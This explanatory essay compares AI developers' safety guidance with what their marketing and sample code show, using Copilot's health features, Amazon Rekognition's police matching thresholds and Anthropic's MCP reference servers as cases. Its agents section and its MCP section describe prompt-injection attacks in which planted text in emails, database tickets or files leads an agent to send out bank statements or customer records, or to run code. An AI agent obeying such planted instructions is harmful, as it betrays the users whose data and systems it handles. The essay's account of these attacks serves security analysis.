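# When AI Developers' Marketing, Sample Code and Partnerships Contradict Their Own Safety Guidance

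## What counts as a gap between guidance and practice

AI developers publish guidance on how people should and should not use their products. They also advertise those products, demonstrate them at launch events, give away sample code and sign up partners to sell them. Sometimes the advertising or code shows a use that the company's own guidance warns against. Documented cases include Amazon's face recognition service, Tesla's driver assistance and chatbots in children's toys.

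Microsoft provided a small example in October 2025. On the 23rd, Microsoft's *Human-centered AI* (2025), a blog post, announced new features for Copilot, its consumer chatbot. One feature, Copilot for health, would answer health questions using sources like Harvard Health and match people with doctors. Microsoft wrote that the goal was to help users "take control of" their health. New terms of use for Copilot took effect the next day. In them Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice." According to a footnote in the blog post, the health features were available only to American users of the Copilot website and iPhone app, both of which the terms cover.

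After Reddit users noticed the wording, Microsoft told the news site Windows Latest (2026) in April 2026 that the "entertainment purposes" phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days inside the Bing search engine. The company said the phrase no longer reflected how people use the product and would change at the next update. This plausibly explains where the phrase came from, but it explains less well why the phrase was still there, because Microsoft's summary of changes for October 2025 lists a rewrite to make the terms "clearer and simpler". Microsoft also did not explain the sentence about important advice.

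### Who writes what, and for whom

Safety guidance means whatever a developer publishes about how people should or should not use its product. Some of it is contractual, such as the usage policy, which lawyers and policy staff usually draft to set rules for what customers may do with a model or service. Model cards and system cards are technical reports that accompany a new model, written mostly by research and safety teams and read most closely by other specialists. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports known limitations and safety test results in its system cards, and also publishes help pages and user guides for everyday users. Manuals and technical documentation also count as safety guidance.

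Promotional material is what a developer or its partner publishes to win users, including product pages, launch events, demonstrations, customer stories and sales presentations. Marketing and sales staff produce most of it, for people who have not yet decided to buy. Sample code is working code that a developer publishes for others to copy or learn from. Engineers write it for other programmers, who build products on it. The people who use those products will probably never see the sample or the documentation that explains its limits.

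With so many hands involved, a gap can open without anyone intending it. A lawyer may never watch the launch video.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap exists when a developer's promotional material, sample code or partnership differs from its safety guidance for the same product, audience and time. Requiring all three to match rules out many easy accusations. For example, Microsoft's consumer terms do not generally apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the separate product for office software. An advertisement that shows an accountant relying on Microsoft 365 Copilot would therefore not be a gap, even though it would look odd next to the entertainment clause in the consumer terms.

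Gaps come in three kinds, each with an invented example here:

- A direct contradiction: the material shows or recommends what the guidance advises against. (The manual for a translation app warns against using it for medical consent forms, and the advertisement shows a surgeon doing exactly that.)
- A dropped caveat: the material shows a permitted use but leaves out a condition that the guidance attaches to it. (A help page allows a bank to screen loan applications with a model provided that a person reviews every refusal, and the customer story has no reviewer in it.)
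- An unsafe default: the product's standard setting is less cautious than the setting the guidance recommends. (The set-up guide recommends that an email assistant ask before sending anything, and the assistant arrives with asking switched off.)

The Copilot pair is arguably the closest to a direct contradiction. Health would be on almost any list of important subjects, and Microsoft promised "reliable information" on it in the blog post. But Microsoft did not define "important advice" or suggest that anyone avoid seeing a doctor.

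Whether a dropped caveat counts as a gap is easier to dispute, since a thirty-second advertisement cannot repeat a manual. A fair test is whether the use is acceptable only if the missing condition is met. By that test, leaving out a requirement for human review of loan refusals counts as a gap, but leaving out a note that features vary by country does not.

A warning that tells the reader to do or avoid something specific is guidance, whichever department wrote it. Developers can also argue more generally that nobody should read legal boilerplate as advice, and Windows Latest made roughly this point when it described cautious terms of use as normal for AI companies. The argument has some merit for broad disclaimers such as "use at your own risk", because any advertisement would contradict them if they counted as safety guidance. But "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" is specific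 enough to follow, and Microsoft should not have published it if it did not want people to follow it.

A partner can also create a gap. Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids tenant screening, and a reseller offers the same model to landlords for that purpose. The developer has published nothing inconsistent, yet a landlord who reads only the reseller's brochure will conclude screening is an approved use. How much blame the developer deserves depends on facts that outsiders often cannot see, such as whether its contract with the reseller included the prohibition and whether it knew about the brochure.

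Some things that critics complain about are not gaps:

- A customer who misuses a product against clear advice. If the guidance and the advertising agree, the fault is in the use.
- A change of policy that the developer announces before it promotes the new use. People may think the new policy worse than the old one, but the developer's statements are consistent. Had Microsoft removed the sentence on important advice before it launched Copilot for health, there would have been no contradiction. Removing it afterwards ends the gap without undoing the months in which it existed.
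- An exaggerated claim of ability that no guidance contradicts. A company that calls its chatbot the cleverest in the world may be guilty of false advertising, which is a different complaint.

### Why people copy examples and keep defaults

Gaps between guidance and practice would matter much less if users read the guidance and followed it when the two conflicted. The best evidence on this comes from programmers and suggests that people can read the guidance and still copy sample code that contradicts it.

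Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four programming tasks, such as storing a user's password on a phone. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes per task. One group could use only the official Android documentation. Another could use only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code ready to paste. A third group had two books, and the fourth could use anything. The researchers checked beforehand that each resource contained a secure solution to every task, and they avoided mentioning security in the instructions.

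| Permitted resource | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51.4% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 65.5% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73.0% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 85.7% |

The Stack Overflow and documentation groups each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, against three from the documentation group, who more often failed to finish. The percentages alone therefore give the slightly misleading impression that Stack Overflow made good programmers careless. Ready-made code let people complete a task they might otherwise have abandoned, which is also how it spread the flaws.

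The free-choice group is the most relevant to gaps. Its members visited the official documentation more often than Stack Overflow, yet their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Acar and colleagues watched them read the documentation for a while and then paste in a snippet as time ran short.

This was a small laboratory study, though the 14 participants with professional experience did no better on security than the rest. A bigger difference is that strangers write the code on Stack Overflow, while in a gap the faulty sample comes from the AI developer itself. That is probably worse, because official documentation was the safest resource in the experiment and programmers have less reason to distrust it.

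Copied code also reaches many finished products. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, scanned 1.3 million Android apps for security-related snippets that also appear on Stack Overflow. They found such snippets in 15.4% of the apps, or about 200,000, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. A match does not prove that the programmer copied the code from Stack Overflow, so the figures are better evidence of how widely insecure snippets circulate than of where they come from.

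Agents, AI systems that can take actions such as editing files or sending email, now do much of the copying. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks in real software projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure solutions differed by an average of 35.4%. When agents instead built a new web application, either alongside insecure but unrelated ones or alongside none, the difference was only 3.4%. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

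When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance was not the main problem. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to other code in the project 76.5% of the time. The study did not test developers' published samples, but a programmer who starts a project from a sample puts it where an agent will look for a pattern. Secure neighbouring code also made the agents' work more secure, so a careful sample should improve the code that agents add to it.

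Research on defaults has mostly studied choices such as organ donation and pension saving. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely, with ten of the 58 comparisons showing no significant effect and two showing the reverse, so the 27-point average is not a reliable prediction for any particular software setting.

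The explanation may apply here better than the number does. Keeping a default takes no effort, but Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people saw them as the status quo or as a recommendation. A user who finds a setting already switched on has some reason to think the developer recommends it. When that default is unsafe, the developer recommends a different setting on a page the user may never open.

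Older research found that people paid less attention to security messages the more often they saw them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to an agent's requests for permission to act. How closely people checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, among other things. Drawing on both the older research and their own, Salerno and colleagues caution that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

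### Agents and prompt injection

Agents add risk because they can act on a mistake before anyone has checked it. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, making the system act for the attacker. The attack works because an agent receives its user's request and outside material, such as web pages and emails, in the same conversation and may fail to tell which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with overnight emails. One email, sent by an attacker, contains text that misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

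OpenAI called this an unsolved research problem in November 2025, but said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique widely. Most of its advice to users therefore sets conditions on how they use an agent. They should give it access only to the data a task needs, check each action before confirming it, and watch it while it works on a sensitive site such as a bank's. They should also avoid broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". But an agent looks most impressive in an advertisement when it does a great deal on a vague request with nobody watching, which is roughly the use that OpenAI advises against.

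### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that the law doesn't require the developer to make. The White House announced the first large set on 21 July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, identifies eight commitments and describes them as non-binding. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them.

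In one of the eight commitments, the companies agreed to publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate and inappropriate, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). This made publishing safety guidance a commitment, and Anthropic still lists its system cards, usage policy and user guides among the ways it meets its voluntary commitments. But a company could keep this commitment to the letter by publishing a full and honest list of inappropriate uses, and still advertise one of those uses.

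Governments still rely on such promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

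## Amazon Rekognition: police matching thresholds and the published sample code

The dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, is mostly about the minimum score a match should need before police consider it. Rekognition compares faces in photographs and is sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm. In July 2018 AWS told police to ignore any match that scored below 99 out of 100. The service's default minimum was 80, and one version of the sample code for police that had appeared on Amazon's blog a year earlier set it below 1.

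### How a face search works

According to AWS's service card for Rekognition, a technical summary for customers, the software finds the face in a photo, crops it and turns it upright. It then converts the crop into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face, and compares that vector with another to produce a similarity score from 0 to 100. When police search for a suspect, the software compares the suspect's vector with every vector in a collection that the police have built, such as a county's mugshots.

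Rekognition returns candidates in order of similarity score, but it does not establish whether two photos show the same person. The customer chooses a similarity threshold, which is the lowest score that will appear in the results. If the four highest scores in a search are 96, 88, 83 and 79, a threshold of 99 returns nobody, 95 returns one person and 80 returns three.

A similarity score of 96 does not mean a 96% chance that the police have found the right person. AWS and its critics both write the scores with a percent sign and often call the threshold a "confidence" threshold, which can make them look like probabilities. But AWS warns in its public explainer, *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match.

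Two photos of the same person usually score higher than photos of two different people, but the ranges overlap. Bad light or a turned head lowers the score of the right person, and a chance resemblance raises the score of a stranger. A lower threshold is more likely to include the suspect, but most of the extra results will be strangers, since nearly every mugshot in a large collection belongs to somebody else. A higher threshold removes strangers and sometimes the suspect too. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described this trade-off in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* and said that choosing the threshold is always the user's job.

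### The sheriff's office post of June 2017

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was an early police customer. In *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, a guest post on an AWS blog, the office's systems analyst, Adzima (2017), described loading 300,000 mugshots into Rekognition and building a web page and a phone app to search them. The post served as a customer testimonial and provided sample code for other agencies to copy. Adzima hoped to make Rekognition "the standard for facial recognition in law enforcement".

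In the office's own trial, a detective sent 20 photos of people whose identities only he knew. Staff picked the face they thought matched each photo best, and 75% of the results were right. The office then gave the tool to its officers.

One early success involved a man who walked out of a hardware store without paying. A search using an image from the checkout camera returned four hits with more than 80% similarity. One of the men looked familiar to staff, and a detective found a Facebook photo of him in the same hoodie the thief had worn. Adzima reasonably presented this as an example of the software working, but if the four hits were four different men, as the wording suggests, at least three of them were false matches.

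Amazon's original post did not open at either of its addresses, so this account of the code relies on a copy that a marketing blog republished on 24 June 2017. Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*, a news report from the same month, gives the same details, and Curated SQL, a blog for database programmers, quoted one passage in identical words. The copy has lost the backslashes that the programming language PHP requires in some names, but that kind of damage would not alter a number.

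The web version of the code sends Rekognition a photo and requests at most five faces. It sets no threshold, so Amazon's default applies. That default is 80 in AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the current documentation for this kind of search, and it was probably 80 in 2017 as well, because Route Fifty (2017) reported at the time that the office's system made identifications with "no less than 80 percent accuracy". (Route Fifty confused similarity with accuracy, but the number fits.)

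The phone version does set a threshold:

`searchFaceRequest?.faceMatchThreshold = 0.85;`

Rekognition takes thresholds from 0 to 100, so the post's value of 0.85 means less than 1% and would filter out almost nothing. An officer using the app would see the five closest faces in the database, however poor the resemblance. Critics took the value to mean 85%, which is very likely what Adzima intended. *About-Face*, a 2019 timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the post as using "a confidence threshold set to 85 percent".

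This reading could be wrong in several ways. The 0-to-100 range comes from current documentation, although a face-comparison script in AWS's general code examples, dated 2018, sets the threshold to 70, so the scale was the same within about a year of the post. Rekognition might also have corrected values that were too low. It does so today for live video, raising anything under 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, but AWS mentions no such correction for photo searches. The app that deputies carried may also have differed from the code in the post.

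Writing 0.85 for 85% is an easy mistake, since much software expresses confidence as a fraction of one. Amazon evidently did not catch it before publishing, so its sample code for police looked stricter than the default but was far looser. This is a good reason to check any value in sample code against the range the software accepts.

The web version of the post probably agreed with Amazon's guidance in June 2017. There is no sign that AWS was then telling police to use 99%, and a year later its website apparently still recommended 80% for recognizing human faces. The conflict began in July 2018, when Amazon announced a much higher figure for police. POGO could still describe the code in 2019, which suggests that Amazon had left the post online without a correction.

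### The ACLU test and Amazon's two answers

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails between Amazon and local police. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, Amazon promoted Rekognition as able to identify up to 100 people in one image and follow people through live video of crowds, and encouraged police to run it on body camera footage.

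The ACLU then tested Rekognition itself and reported the results on 26 July in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). It built a collection of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to someone else's arrest photo. The test cost $12.33, and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, independently verified the results.

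Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, compared with the five or six expected if false matches were spread evenly. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with earlier research on face recognition.

An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News the same day that an 80% threshold was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and that Amazon guided police to set at least 95%. Matt Wood, a general manager at AWS, then responded in a post dated 27 July, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). He conceded that the default was 80%, called it the wrong setting for public safety, and wrote that AWS would "continue to recommend" at least 99% for police matches.

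The word "continue" implies that AWS had already been telling police to use 99%, but a colleague had given the figure as 95% about a day earlier. Jacob Snow, the ACLU lawyer who reported the test, also told BuzzFeed News that Amazon was recommending 80% for human faces on its website at the time. If AWS had been giving police the 99% figure all along, neither its spokesperson nor its first well-known police customer knew.

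Amazon was right on the technical point. Wood said that AWS had repeated the test at a 99% threshold against a collection 30 times larger and got no false matches. Grother agreed that the ACLU's threshold did not suit the task. But the members of Congress were presumably not in the mugshot collection, so a test like this can only count false matches. It cannot show how many real suspects a 99% threshold would miss.

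Snow replied that Amazon did not ask customers what they wanted Rekognition for, and set one default for all of them. This seems like the better argument. Testing at the default shows what customers get if they change nothing, although it is a poor way to learn what Rekognition can do when configured well. The web code on Amazon's blog also kept the default.

This makes the 80% default unsafe for police use by Amazon's own account. It is harmless for a family photo album, so raising it for everyone would annoy many customers for little benefit. AWS could instead have removed the default and made each customer choose a threshold.

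### What the error rate means for a sheriff's office

Twenty-eight errors sounds like a lot or a little depending on what one divides by. The ACLU compared 535 faces with 25,000 photos, which is about 13.4 million comparisons. Rekognition therefore made roughly two false matches per million comparisons:

28 / (535 × 25,000) ≈ 0.0000021

That is a very low rate. Forrester, a market research firm, was advising buyers at the time to accept up to one false match in 50,000, which is about ten times worse. But a sheriff's office makes 300,000 comparisons every time it searches for one person:

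0.0000021 × 300,000 ≈ 0.6

So a search at the default setting would return an average of 0.6 false matches, whether or not the suspect was in the collection. The office logged over 1,000 searches in 2018, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Amazon Rekognition*. At the default setting, those searches would have returned more than 600 false matches.

This is a rough estimate and rests on several assumptions:

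- Each of the 28 members matched only one mugshot. When Comparitech, a technology review site, later repeated the test, some politicians matched several mugshots and it counted each politician once. If the ACLU did likewise, the true rate per comparison was higher.
- The county's pictures behave like the ACLU's. Official portraits are sharp and face the camera, unlike most stills from a shop's security camera, and it is hard to know which way this pushes the error rate.
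- The threshold is 80. At the phone version's 0.85, every search would return five faces, and most or all of them would be strangers.

The average also doesn't show how the false matches are distributed across searches. If they were distributed at random, a little under half of all searches would return at least one false match. In practice, some faces probably produce several false matches and others none.

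AWS reports in the service card that iBeta, an accredited testing lab, later tested Rekognition at a stricter threshold of 95 on six groups of people divided by skin tone and gender. In the worst group, it made about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons and missed the right person fewer than three times in 10,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ACLU's because the software was newer and the comparisons were different. The test photos were well lit and unobstructed, and with photos like that a high threshold adds almost no missed matches, but the sheriff's office often worked with much worse ones.

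### "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold"

In late January 2019, Wood repeated the 99% figure in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. The post criticized an MIT Media Lab study that had found Rekognition made more mistakes when classifying women and people with darker skin. Wood reasonably objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis (guessing someone's gender, for instance), a separate feature from face matching. Wood added that police looking for a suspect should use the 99% threshold "(as documented)" and treat the result as only one element of an investigation.

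About a week later Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office whether it followed this advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied.

That sentence could mean two things. If the Oregon office left the setting out, as the web code does, Amazon's default of 80% applied. POGO instead reported that the system displayed the five best candidates no matter how low they scored, as the phone code would. Either arrangement would allow matches scoring well below 99%.

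In its defence, the office told Gizmodo that it had always treated search results as leads for investigators, never as matches, and that its policy barred anyone from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. A spokesperson had given The Register (2018) a similar account months earlier, saying that a deputy had to verify independently that any possible match was worth investigating. One of the office's slides also showed a correct identification that had scored 96.03%, which Amazon's recommended 99% threshold would have hidden.

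One slide cannot show how often this happens. Grother, who had no stake in the argument, thought a threshold near zero could be sensible if investigators had time to review the candidates. His example was the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, where the suspect refused to give his name and officials identified him by running his photo through the state's database. He thought high thresholds were for agencies with a huge number of searches or too few people to check them; Washington County was running about three searches a day.

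AWS says in its public explainer that police need human judgment, but the same explainer lists as a misconception the belief that people match faces better than machines do. If AWS is right about that, a deputy looking at five faces that the software picked for their resemblance is not much of a check on the software, and the protection has to come from other evidence, like the hoodie. The sheriff's office policy did require something beyond the lead, but Gizmodo also learned that the office's investigators had received no direct training on the tool.

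Amazon defended its customer. AWS had just promised to suspend irresponsible users, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who did not use the 99% threshold were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. According to POGO, AWS's general manager of artificial intelligence wrote on Twitter that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven", and an AWS spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

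This is a reasonable defence of the sheriff's office, but it does not accurately describe Amazon's guidance, which asked for human review in addition to a high matching threshold, not in place of one. Wood had written only days before that police should use results of at least 99%, "and even then" as one item among many in a human decision. Amazon's documentation did allow lower thresholds for some purposes, such as finding missing persons, but Gizmodo's source said that the office used Rekognition in cases from theft to homicide. Amazon directly contradicted its own documentation by publicly endorsing a practice that the documentation advised against.

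Soon afterwards, in policy guidelines it offered to lawmakers, Amazon went back to calling for a 99% threshold and human review in law enforcement. ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* covered the guidelines.

The sheriff's practice may well have been better than the guidance. If Amazon thought so, it could have rewritten the guidance to permit lower thresholds when trained staff check every candidate match. Instead, it held the ACLU to the 99% threshold but excused the police from it.

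### The halt on police use, and the default today

In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. In May 2021, Amazon extended it indefinitely. AWS still listed the moratorium in the service card dated October 2024.

The halt is narrower than it first sounded, covering only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. Police may still search for missing people, as Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* explains. Archived copies of Amazon's terms include the limit to criminal investigations from 26 June 2020 onward, about two weeks after the announcement. In January 2024, a US government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find items such as weapons and nudity in images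 and videos. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach, and that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. The FBI declined to comment on which features it could use.

Amazon hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress has not done so. In September 2026, some members were trying again with a bill to require explicit authorization for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

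Rekognition's default matching threshold was still 80% in July 2026, according to AWS's documentation. The public explainer recommends 99% wherever highly accurate matches are important and gives police work as an example. The default now matters less for American detectives, because Amazon's terms bar them from running face-matching searches in criminal cases, but other customers can still start at 80%.

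The halt does not cover armies. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not establish what threshold the military used or whether people reviewed the results. The military declined to comment. AWS said that it had no visibility into its customers' workloads. If so, it is hard to see how it would learn that a customer had ignored its advice on thresholds.

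## Anthropic's example servers for connecting AI to other software

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, along with working examples called reference servers. The standard required every server to check its inputs, but researchers later found that at least three of Anthropic's own examples did not do so properly. The requirement and the examples came out together, whereas Amazon's sample code for police appeared a year before the guidance it conflicted with.

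### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that gives a model access to something outside it, such as a database, a folder of files or a Slack account. The application the person is using, such as Claude Desktop, is the client. The client requests a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, purpose and expected inputs. When the model selects a tool, it also writes the inputs. The client sends these to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read.

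Because the model writes the inputs, an attacker can use prompt injection to control what reaches the server. The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification required servers to "Validate all tool inputs". It recommended that clients "Prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" and show the user the inputs before sending them. It also recommended that there "always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls.

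In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason. Checking inputs was therefore the stricter of the two rules, and it applied to whoever wrote the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, still contains both rules.

When Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it offered "pre-built MCP servers for popular enterprise systems", including Slack, Git and Postgres, to help developers start exploring. The collection's introductory page, or README, called them "reference implementations" that showed how to give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources". The opening of a January 2025 copy, Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol servers*, has no warning against using the servers in finished products.

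### The SQLite server

Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a common database program, let a model read and change a database. The security company Trend Micro reported in *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* that the server was open to SQL injection, an old type of attack in which text meant as data runs as a database command. The server did not use the usual defence, which is to send commands and data separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, has put this defence first among its recommendations for over a decade.

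The flaw can do more damage when an agent uses the database. Trend Micro described a hypothetical support desk where an agent reads customers' tickets. An attacker could use the flaw to plant instructions among the tickets, and an agent that treats the database as trusted might follow them and email out customer records. Trend Micro did not report that anyone had done this.

The company privately reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the server on 29 May, meaning that it had stopped maintaining the code but left it online. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no fix.

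By April 2025, an outside contributor to the Model Context Protocol repository had already proposed stricter rules on which database commands one of the server's tools would accept, and a maintainer had labelled the issue a bug. The maintainer later replied that the server had been moved to the archive "to reduce maintenance overhead". The proposal might not have fixed the vulnerability that Trend Micro found, but it also concerned the need to check inputs.

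According to Trend Micro, developers had copied the server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it. That number probably overstates interest in SQLite, because developers on GitHub, which hosts the code, copy whole repositories, and this one also contained the servers for Slack, Git and many other programs. Trend Micro's statement that many copies were "likely in production" is also a guess. But people could install the server without copying the repository, so the true number of users could be higher or lower.

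Some developers built on the examples. *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes adding tests for SQL injection because the original server "had a vulnerability as reported in the news". The evidence of continued use is firmer for the reference server for Postgres, another database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in that server that let researchers bypass its read-only restriction. Anthropic retired the server in July 2025, but in August it was still getting 21,000 downloads a week from one site alone. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this does not mean 21,000 new users.

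### The Git server

Programmers use Git to track changes to their code. On 20 January 2026, Cyata, a startup that sells security for AI agents, disclosed three flaws in the reference Git server. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* traces all three to inputs the server did not check. For example, a user could specify the one repository the server should work on, but the server never checked requests against that setting.

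An attacker who got a model to read a malicious file or web page could use the flaws to read or delete files elsewhere on the computer. If the user had also installed the reference server for handling files, the attacker could run programs on the computer too. Cyata found that these attacks worked in the standard configuration.

| What the server failed to check | GitLab's severity score (out of 10) | First safe version |
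|---|---|---|
| Where it created a new repository | 8.8 | 2025.9.25 |
| Text that it passed to Git as a command | 7.1 | 2025.12.18 |
| Whether a request stayed within the chosen repository | 8.1 | 2025.12.18 |

The scores come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143*, *CVE-2025-68144* and *CVE-2025-68145*, entries in a public database of software flaws, and all three scores are high. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reported that GitHub rated the flaws medium. Cyata thought the ratings differed because GitHub had used a newer version of the same scoring system.

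Anthropic took almost six months to finish the repairs. Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, and a day later Anthropic marked it "informative", a label for reports that need no immediate action. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July, this time showing that an attacker could run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. Cyata dates the fix to 17 December, but GitLab and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, in its entry *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), both report that version 2025.9.25 had already fixed the first flaw by removing the tool responsible. If the version number is a date, that fix came out in late September. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, found no evidence that attackers had used any of the three flaws.

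The December repairs left a fourth, similar flaw in place. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), which lists the flaw as medium severity, the Git server accepted files from outside the repository until version 2026.1.14.

Anthropic seems to have had a policy of repairing active servers and leaving archived ones alone. This is a common way to run a software project, but it was too lenient here, because the SQLite server had its flaw while Anthropic was still offering it to developers, and Trend Micro's suggested quick fix was only a few lines long.

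### New owners and new labels

On 9 December 2025, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced, Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. The last fixes for the three flaws Cyata reported came eight days after the handover.

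An April 2026 copy of the Model Context Protocol README names the "MCP steering group" as the maintainer of the reference servers, although its last line still reads "Managed by Anthropic". Seven servers remain active and thirteen are archived.

The README now describes the servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and tells developers to work out their own security requirements. This warning was probably added in the first half of 2025, because it is missing from the top of the January copy, and Trend Micro acknowledged after its June report that Anthropic clearly advertised the code as unsuitable for production. Anyone who copied the servers in the first weeks would have seen only the words "reference implementations".

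Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, in a copy from February 2026, goes further by declaring the repository "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". The maintainers have done better than this suggests, since NIST's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the US government's entry for the fourth Git flaw, dates from the same month and links to the repository's own security advisory.

Other parts of the same project still point users the opposite way:

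- The README's sample configuration for Claude Desktop installs the GitHub and Postgres servers, both of which the README lists as archived. The Postgres server is the one in which Datadog found its flaw.
- The archive's notice, preserved in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, rules out any further security fixes and sends readers to the active repository "for production use". The warning in the active repository is that nothing there is ready for production.
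- The official Model Context Protocol examples page describes the servers as letting models "securely access tools and data sources" and explains how to run them, without the production warning. It does sensibly advise users to install an exact version and update it when a security fix comes out.

The examples page is a dropped caveat. The sample configuration is worse, since it recommends software that the maintainers have publicly stopped repairing.

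### Whether "demonstration only" settles responsibility

Anthropic has a fairly good defence against a company that read the warning and put an unmodified server into its product anyway. The code was free, Anthropic had labelled it, and professional developers should know to review what they install. Requiring companies to maintain every example forever would also lead them to publish fewer, which would be a loss to programmers.

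But the warning covers only one way of using an example. The README describes the servers as "educational examples for developers building their own MCP servers", so developers are meant to imitate them. A developer who obeyed the warning and wrote a new database server from scratch, but copied the SQLite example's way of handling commands, would reproduce its flaw. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, made this point to SiliconANGLE when he called the Git server "the one developers are expected to copy". Cyata and Trend Micro both sell security products and benefit from alarm about insecure agents, but Tal is right that reference servers are meant to be copied. Coding agents probably make the problem worse, since they readily reproduced insecure patterns from nearby code in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

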